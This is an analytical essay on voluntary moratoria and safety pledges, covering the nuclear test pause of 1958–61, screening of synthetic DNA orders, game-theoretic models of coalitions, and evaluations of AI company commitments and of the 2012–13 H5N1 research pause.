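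On 22 August 1958, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop nuclear testing for one year from the start of negotiations, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union". Britain made a similar offer. The Soviet Union had already halted its own tests, but no other country had joined it. It resumed testing that autumn and conducted two more tests after the talks opened on 31 October. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* of 7 November, Eisenhower (1958) said that these two tests released the United States from its offer, but that it would refrain from testing for the time being. The Soviet Union then stopped as well. If Eisenhower had treated the first breach as final, the moratorium would have ended within days.

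Detecting underground tests proved harder than the scientists had thought. TIME's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate* reported that the Americans had reanalysed one of their own underground tests and found that instruments could not accurately detect explosions below 20 kilotons, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Refraining from tests was also delaying American weapons, including a smaller warhead for the Minuteman missile.

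The United States extended its pledge to the end of 1959 and then let it lapse. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) accused "politically guided" Soviet experts of refusing to consider the seismic evidence seriously. He said the United States was free to resume testing but would announce any resumption in advance. That August, the Soviet Union had promised not to test unless the Western powers did.

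France, which had not promised to refrain from testing, tested its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960 and had tested four by the end of April 1961. Soviet officials complained that an ally of the United States was testing while the Soviet Union was not.

On 31 August 1961, less than three weeks after the Berlin Wall went up, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, citing the French tests among other reasons. It began the next day and carried out more than 50 tests in just over two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, at about 50 megatons. President John F. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, but the United States did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962.

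Better assurance might have helped with part of this. Neither side could rule out small underground tests by the other, the American pledge had expired, and the two sides had not agreed how much testing by outsiders would end the moratorium. The Soviet Union had also not promised to give notice before resuming tests, so it could prepare in secret while the Americans fell behind.

But the Soviet Union also had an interest in testing. TIME's *The Atom Nuclear Tests Stop* reported in 1958 that the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations wanted to keep testing until his country reached rough parity with the United States and Britain for that year. It also quoted a theory, passed on by Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, that the Geneva talks on detection had shown Soviet scientists how far behind they were. If so, talks meant to make restraint verifiable had given the Soviet Union a new reason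 to test. By 1961 Soviet designers also had nearly three years of untested ideas, and Nikita Khrushchev wanted to pressure the West over Berlin.

The evidence suggests that the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing more because testing served its interests than because it feared American tests. Khrushchev told his weapons scientists in July 1961 that testing would resume in the autumn. The United States had promised to give notice before resuming its own tests and had not given any, so a government that feared only American tests could have waited. Waiting would still have been risky, though, because Kennedy was under pressure at home to resume and a Soviet test series took months to prepare.

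In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It needed no inspectors because it allowed underground tests, the kind that neither side could reliably detect. Both sides were also more willing to sign because they had completed large series of atmospheric tests and could continue underground, the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them, and the public was worried about fallout. The treaty survived even though France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

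### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, by the American think tank IFP, notes that the genome of the virus behind Covid-19 is only 30,000 bases (letters of genetic code) long. A skilled person could therefore reconstruct some viruses from ordered DNA. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) recounts how a Guardian reporter had a piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat in 2006. In 2009, five major suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and wrote a shared screening protocol.

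A DNA supplier that screens orders compares each one with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack, who works at one such company, writes in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is expensive, delays some orders and occasionally means turning business away, while a supplier that skips it may win the order. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) calls the cost modest but agrees that the market favours companies that avoid it.

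That advantage grows as DNA gets cheaper. A hypothetical screening cost of $5 per order would add 5 per cent to a $100 order and 25 per cent to a $20 one. Jaime Yassif of NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, estimates that consortium members have 80 per cent of the world market and warns that the fixed cost of screening is straining the voluntary system.

Suppliers seem to be in a prisoner's dilemma on at least some orders. Gammack calls the consortium largely an honour system and asks Congress for enforceable rules that would bind his own company. His request fits that pattern, although a large supplier might also want such rules because they would burden smaller rivals. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) finds the worry about smaller rivals largely unpersuasive, since the market is fragmented and cheap screening tools exist.

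The American government has tried to change the payoffs by regulating buyers. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the rules from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a requirement on federally funded researchers, which an executive order overturned in mid-2025. Under the replacement policy, released on 5 November 2026, anyone with federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from certified suppliers, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

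To qualify, suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Under the previous framework, suppliers checked stretches of 200 nucleotides, with a change due in October 2026 (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify the screening software and test suppliers with simulated attacks. Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against a whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to police their own staff.

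The effect on a supplier depends on who its customers are. Suppose a company has sales of $10 million a year, makes a 20 per cent profit on them before screening, and would spend $500,000 a year to screen. If it would lose all its federally funded customers by not screening, it gains by screening only if those customers account for more than a quarter of its sales. NTI observes that a company that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening.

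*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, gives American specialists' reactions to new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do the work in time. Kevin Esvelt welcomed the policy but pointed out that it doesn't cover short sequences. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worried about the many synthesis machines already in laboratories, which manufacturers may offer to buy back but don't have to.

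Congress could extend screening to every buyer. The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes a bill from January that would direct the Commerce Department to make all suppliers screen orders and customers. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that scientists, technologists and former White House officials called in June for mandatory screening. Congress had passed neither the Senate bill nor a similar House bill when NTI wrote on 12 November.

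Suppliers are more willing to screen if they know their rivals do, but a public list of those that screen also helps attackers find those that don't. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a target for 2030 of more than 80 per cent of companies screening, with 90 per cent of suppliers correctly identifying dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want attackers to remain unsure which suppliers might let an order through. On those figures, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would fail about 72 per cent of the time, while one who knew which companies did not screen would face no check. Suppliers could show their results to one another and to the government without publishing them, but buyers still have to know who is certified.

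### The most optimistic actor decides

Sometimes an actor goes ahead only because it has misjudged the danger, not because it fears its rivals or wants to beat them. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. If any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step alone, whether it is taken depends on the most optimistic of them.

Suppose that publishing a result would do net harm of 1. Each laboratory estimates the effect separately, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1, and publishes if it estimates a net benefit. A single laboratory would mistakenly publish 16 per cent of the time.

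| Laboratories able to publish | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 per cent |
| 2 | 29 per cent |
| 5 | 58 per cent |
| 10 | 82 per cent |
| 20 | 97 per cent |

These laboratories need to compare estimates before acting. Reassurance would not help, because none of them is acting out of distrust. If five laboratories published only when a majority thought it safe, the chance of a mistake would fall from 58 to 3 per cent, and if they averaged their estimates it would fall to about 1 per cent. Both methods work less well when the laboratories all rely on the same faulty data, because their errors are then no longer independent.

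Deferring to the group also has a drawback, because a lone optimist is sometimes right. Rules that let any member block a step create the opposite problem, in which the most pessimistic member decides. An actor that alone thinks a step is safe should at least ask why the others, who could also have taken it, have not.

If a DNA supplier turns down a suspicious order and its rivals don't hear about it, the most trusting of them may still fill it. Under the November policy, screeners must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, which could warn other suppliers.

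### How many members are enough, and who should go first

Some agreements are worth making even if not everyone joins. In the earlier example of five laboratories, a laboratory that gives up a risky line of research loses 1 but makes all five safer, which is worth 0.5 to each.

| Laboratories that give it up | Payoff for each member | Payoff for each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
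| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.5 | – |

The smallest coalition worth having has three members, and it can hold together. If one member left, the other two would no longer gain anything and would probably stop cooperating, which would reduce the leaver's payoff from 0.5 to 0. A coalition of four is less stable, because a member that left would get 1.5 instead of 1 as long as the other three kept cooperating. Scott Barrett found a similar difficulty in his 1994 models of environmental treaties, where large memberships were stable only when there was little to gain from cooperating. To get beyond three, the members need an assurance contract that requires more signatures, or some way to penalise outsiders.

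The smallest useful coalition depends on how the harm arises. Fallout grows with the number of tests, so an agreement among the three states that had done all the testing was useful even without France. If a single release is enough to cause the harm, as it might be with mirror bacteria, a partial coalition can only delay the release or make it less likely.

Starting with the leaders is usually quickest, since there are few of them and they often have influence over the rest. Five suppliers were enough to start the DNA consortium. But an agreement among leaders locks in their lead, and those behind may see it as a way to keep them behind. The Soviet demand for parity in 1958 and the French refusal to stop fit this pattern. An organiser can make joining more attractive to latecomers by sharing the benefits of the safe part of the technology, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises to do with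 nuclear power.

### What to do about holdouts

Members can make it cheaper for a holdout to join. Yassif describes work by NTI and the World Economic Forum on a common screening tool, which would help suppliers that cannot afford to build their own.

Members can also make staying out more expensive by restricting trade with non-members, as the Montreal Protocol did for ozone-depleting chemicals. A rule covering every American buyer of synthetic DNA would work in much the same way. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that suppliers that refused to comply would lose the world's largest market. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that access to American customers may spread screening abroad without a treaty. The pressure could be considerable, since AEI's *Competitive Compliance* puts the American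 share of the world's DNA synthesis market at 55 per cent.

A holdout that does not need American customers can ignore such a rule. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimates that China has about 34 per cent of the world's suppliers and warns that one lax supplier can undo everyone else's work. It recommends putting screening on the agenda of the US-China talks on AI, since neither government has a strong reason to oppose it.

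If members can neither persuade nor pressure a holdout, they have to decide how much of its activity to tolerate, and they should do so before it acts. If the three nuclear powers had agreed in 1958 that a few tests by a newcomer would not release any of them from the testing moratorium, the Soviet Union would have had one less excuse to resume testing.

### When to set an end date

An end date makes an agreement easier to join. Eisenhower could offer one year without nuclear testing when he was not ready to offer a permanent ban. But potential signers may fear that a temporary pause will become permanent, as happened in Germany. In March 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany suspended its seven oldest nuclear reactors for three months and never restarted them.

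In the prisoner's dilemma version, though, a known final year undermines the threat that sustains restraint. In that year there is no future cooperation to lose, so both directors publish. Both can foresee this, so they have nothing to lose by publishing a year earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the first. In experiments published in 1986, however, Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker found that experienced players usually cooperated until shortly before the end, but stopped earlier as they gained experience. The problem does not arise in the assurance version, because a director who expects her rival to hold back in the final year does best to hold back too.

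Where members could gain by cheating, setting a date to decide whether to renew the pause is therefore safer than setting a date to resume work. If members expect a 90 per cent chance of renewal each year, no year is certain to be the last, and w can be as high as 0.9. The pause on recombinant DNA worked somewhat like this, since biologists were waiting for a conference that could extend, change or end it.

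Uncertain renewal can discourage members from complying when compliance requires investment. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) warned that policy reversals between administrations could weaken suppliers' incentive to adopt screening, and urged Congress to put the requirement into law. The 2026 policy calls for a review at least every four years, but a new president could revise it sooner.

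The terms should also specify what happens if the date passes without a decision. From January 1960 the American moratorium on nuclear tests had no end date and was not binding, though the United States promised to give notice before resuming. It would be safer to keep the restraint in force until a member gives notice, and to require a notice period longer than its rivals need to prepare. In 1961 the Soviet Union gave one day's notice, and the United States took nearly eight months to resume atmospheric tests.

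## Judging whether a pledge changed behaviour

When a pause ends or comes up for renewal, its members need to know whether it did any good. People often confuse whether the signers kept a pledge, whether it caused them to hold back, and whether their restraint reduced the danger. A laboratory that never meant to run a dangerous experiment will keep a promise not to run it, but the promise won't have changed its behaviour. Even if a promise stops a laboratory that would have run the experiment, a rival may run it a month later, leaving the danger as great as before.

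Even the claim that everyone kept a pledge is weak if nobody inspected the signers. If two signers secretly break a pledge and each breach has an independent 20 per cent chance of coming to light, there is a 64 per cent chance that outsiders learn of neither. For years, outsiders could not prove that the Soviet Union was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention.

### Measuring the effect

An evaluator should start by listing the acts that would break the pledge, preferably before it takes effect. If two careful readers independently write very different lists, as they would for a general promise to act responsibly, nobody will be able to tell later whether the signers kept their word.

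The next step is to record what signers and similar non-signers did before and after the pledge. Comparing the two groups only afterwards is misleading, because those who already comply have to change the least and so tend to sign first. If 40 out of 100 laboratories sign a pledge not to publish a certain kind of result, for example, many of the 40 may not have been publishing such results anyway, so a lower publication rate among signers would not by itself show that the pledge changed their behaviour.

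| | Held back before the pledge | Held back after it |
|---|---|---|
| 40 signers | 30 (75 per cent) | 36 (90 per cent) |
| 60 others | 12 (20 per cent) | 15 (25 per cent) |

Signers were 55 percentage points more likely than the others to hold back before the pledge, and are 65 points more likely after it. Restraint rose by 15 points among signers and by 5 among the others, so the pledge accounts for about 10 points, or four laboratories, assuming that restraint would have risen equally in both groups without it. That assumption might not hold if a frightening accident affected careful laboratories more.

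Pledges that work through assurance can also change what non-signers do, which further complicates the estimate. If some non-signers held back because they now trusted the signers to do so, the non-signers' 5-point rise is partly an effect of the pledge, and the estimate of 10 points is too low. If some non-signers published because they faced less competition from the signers, the estimate is too high.

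An evaluator should also ask what the signers gave up. Budgets, grant applications and half-finished experiments from before the pledge show what they had planned to do. The timing of a pledge also affects how much they give up. The Soviet Union gave up little at first when it halted nuclear tests in 1958, because it had just completed a large series.

### An experiment with a code of ethics

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by deciding at random who sees a set of principles. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill did this with the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company and to choose between two actions in each of 11 situations. In one situation, the developer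 could copy the company's software to a personal drive to work on it at home, or stay late at the office.

Of the 168 participants, 78 read a short version of the code and could open the full text. The other 90 read only that the company had strong ethical standards. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly in any of the situations. Among the professionals, 5 of the 49 who had read the code would have copied the software, compared with 6 of the 56 who had not.

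The groups in McNamara and colleagues' experiment were too small to rule out a useful effect. In a situation about collecting users' data, 28 per cent of the students who had read the code chose the first option, compared with 44 per cent of those who had not. A real difference of that size would matter, but with only about 30 students in each group, the gap could easily be due to chance. LaCroix and Mohseni cite the experiment as finding that such codes have virtually no influence on professionals in technology, but the experiment can't support a claim that strong. McNamara and colleagues note that several earlier experiments in other fields found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, while others found no effect.

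The experiment tested whether principles cause restraint, but it measured only what people said they would do. It also provides little evidence about joint pledges, because nobody signed anything. Participants who read the code learned nothing about how their rivals would behave, so they could not gain the confidence that Rosa needs in Karl.

One result suggests that knowing about a real scandal might work better. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen emissions scandal in one of the situations was willing to write software that cheats a test. But the researchers did not randomly assign who knew about the scandal, so those students may have differed from the others in other ways.

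### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, including to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report on their limitations. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. For each of the 16 companies, they looked for evidence in what the company itself had published by the end of 2024.

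Two of the researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 answers, compared with about half if they had answered at random. They attributed much of the disagreement to how the commitments were worded, as with a general promise to protect children.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent and Apple lowest with 13 per cent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores also differed greatly between commitments.

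| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking audio and images made with AI | 92 per cent |
| Reporting publicly on models | 64 per cent |
| Testing models by trying to provoke harmful behaviour | 35 per cent |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34 per cent |
| Protecting models from theft | 17 or 23 per cent |

The last figure depends on Palantir, which gets zero in the paper's text and full marks in its table of scores.

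The highest score is partly misleading, because half the companies did not make models that produce audio or images and so could hardly fail. Every company passed the question about reporting what its models can do, but a company looking for customers would report that anyway. The low score for protection against theft may understate companies' security, since a company with good security has reasons not to describe it.

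Selection probably affected the results. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that signed in September. The second group had only two months less to comply, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better.

The audit gives partial evidence about whether companies kept their promises, but it cannot show that the promises changed anything. It has no scores from before the pledge and none for companies that did not sign. The automated search also covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, so the researchers may have given credit for things that companies did before signing.

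### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Each company promised to publish a framework explaining how it would assess and manage severe risks. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. The table combines counts from *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

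| Date | Companies with a published framework |
|---|---|
| May 2024, at the summit | 3 |
| September 2024 | 4 |
| About March 2025, just after the deadline | 11 |
| December 2025 | 12 |

The first three companies to publish frameworks were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) describes the commitments as drawing on those frameworks. These companies had already done what they pledged. For the others, the timing is fairly good evidence that the pledge led them to publish, since only one framework appeared in the four months after Seoul and seven appeared in the roughly six months around the deadline. The pledge was not the only pressure, though, because the European Union was preparing rules that would call for similar documents.

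*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signers had not published a framework, including all three Chinese signers. Two Chinese companies that did not sign, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had not published one either, so signing made no visible difference among these five companies.

The companies also made a much harder promise at Seoul, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it can avoid breaking this promise by making them high or vague. Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34 per cent. These criteria are demanding for a young industry, and a low score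 does not mean that a company broke its promise, since the researchers assessed what the frameworks say and not what the companies did.

Most companies used phrases like "may consider" in their frameworks for major steps such as pausing development, which makes it hard for an outsider to say whether a company has done what it promised. California can now fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework. That should make companies take their frameworks more seriously, but it may also give them another reason to write vague ones.

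In the most recent audit, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Mistral, which had signed at Seoul but published no framework, got an F for safety frameworks, the same as DeepSeek, which had not signed. Z.ai, another signer without a framework, got a D−, the same as Alibaba.

The institute also found that Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. An evaluator who judged each company only by its current policy would miss this. Suppose Rosa promises not to publish any result with a danger rating above 5, then raises the limit to 7 and publishes a result rated 6. The result meets her current limit only because she raised it. An evaluator should therefore keep the first version of every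 pledge and ask the reason for each change, since new evidence can justify a looser rule.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download and adapt. These points apply more to the grades than to the finding about pauses, which readers can check by comparing old and new policies. The institute also states that Anthropic and Meta have substantially implemented their frameworks, but this is based on the companies' own survey answers, which it admits it cannot verify.

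None of these audits measured whether the commitments made AI less dangerous. That would require estimating how much harm the models would have done without the commitments.

### The pause on H5N1 research, 2012–13

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. That year, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made H5N1-based viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In December an American biosecurity advisory board recommended publishing the papers without key details.

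On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, published a letter in Science and Nature announcing a voluntary 60-day pause. It covered research that could make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals and experiments with the strains that already spread between ferrets. Other flu researchers could easily tell which experiments this ruled out. The pause lasted just over a year, until 40 researchers announced its end on 23 January 2013.

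No breach is known, but nobody inspected the laboratories. In May 2013 a team in Harbin led by Chen Hualan, who had signed the letter, published experiments in which hybrids of H5N1 and a human flu virus spread through the air between guinea pigs. This is not evidence of a breach. The team could have done the work before the pause, since results often take a year or more to be published. An evaluator would need the laboratory's dated records to establish when the work was done.

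The signers did give up work they wanted to do. When they ended the pause, they wrote that researchers with permission to resume had a public-health responsibility to do so. However, they had initially offered to pause for only 60 days, and the two leading teams had already finished the experiments that caused the alarm.

It is harder to tell whether the letter caused the restraint. The signers included many of the field's leading researchers, so there are few similar laboratories to compare them with. They were also under pressure from funders and governments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 supported a longer pause, and that summer Anthony Fauci, a senior NIH official, urged researchers to continue it. A team that continued the work would have risked its grants, so it might have stopped even without the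 letter.

The letter may have made more difference to laboratories in Europe and Asia that did not depend on American money than to those that did. When the researchers ended the pause, they told colleagues in the United States, and those elsewhere with American funding, to wait until the American government had set its conditions, which it did in February 2013. The funder therefore decided when those laboratories could restart, and it could probably have stopped them a year earlier too.

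Whether the pause reduced the danger is even less certain. It did not cover publication, and both teams' papers appeared during it, in May and June 2012, so other laboratories could read how to make such viruses. It did prevent a year of experiments in which a virus might have escaped. Suppose five laboratories each had a 0.1 per cent chance of an escape every year. Stopping them for a year would avoid a risk of about 0.5 per cent, but if they then carried out the same programme a year late, the pause would only have postponed that risk. If they used the year to agree on rules that halved the risk over the next ten years of work, the total risk would fall from about 5 to 2.5 per cent.

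In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu viruses at its own laboratories, the American government stopped funding new research that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible. The pause lasted until December 2017 and relied on the government's control of funding rather than on a pledge. The United States introduced new rules for funding this research, but nobody has measured how much safer they made it.
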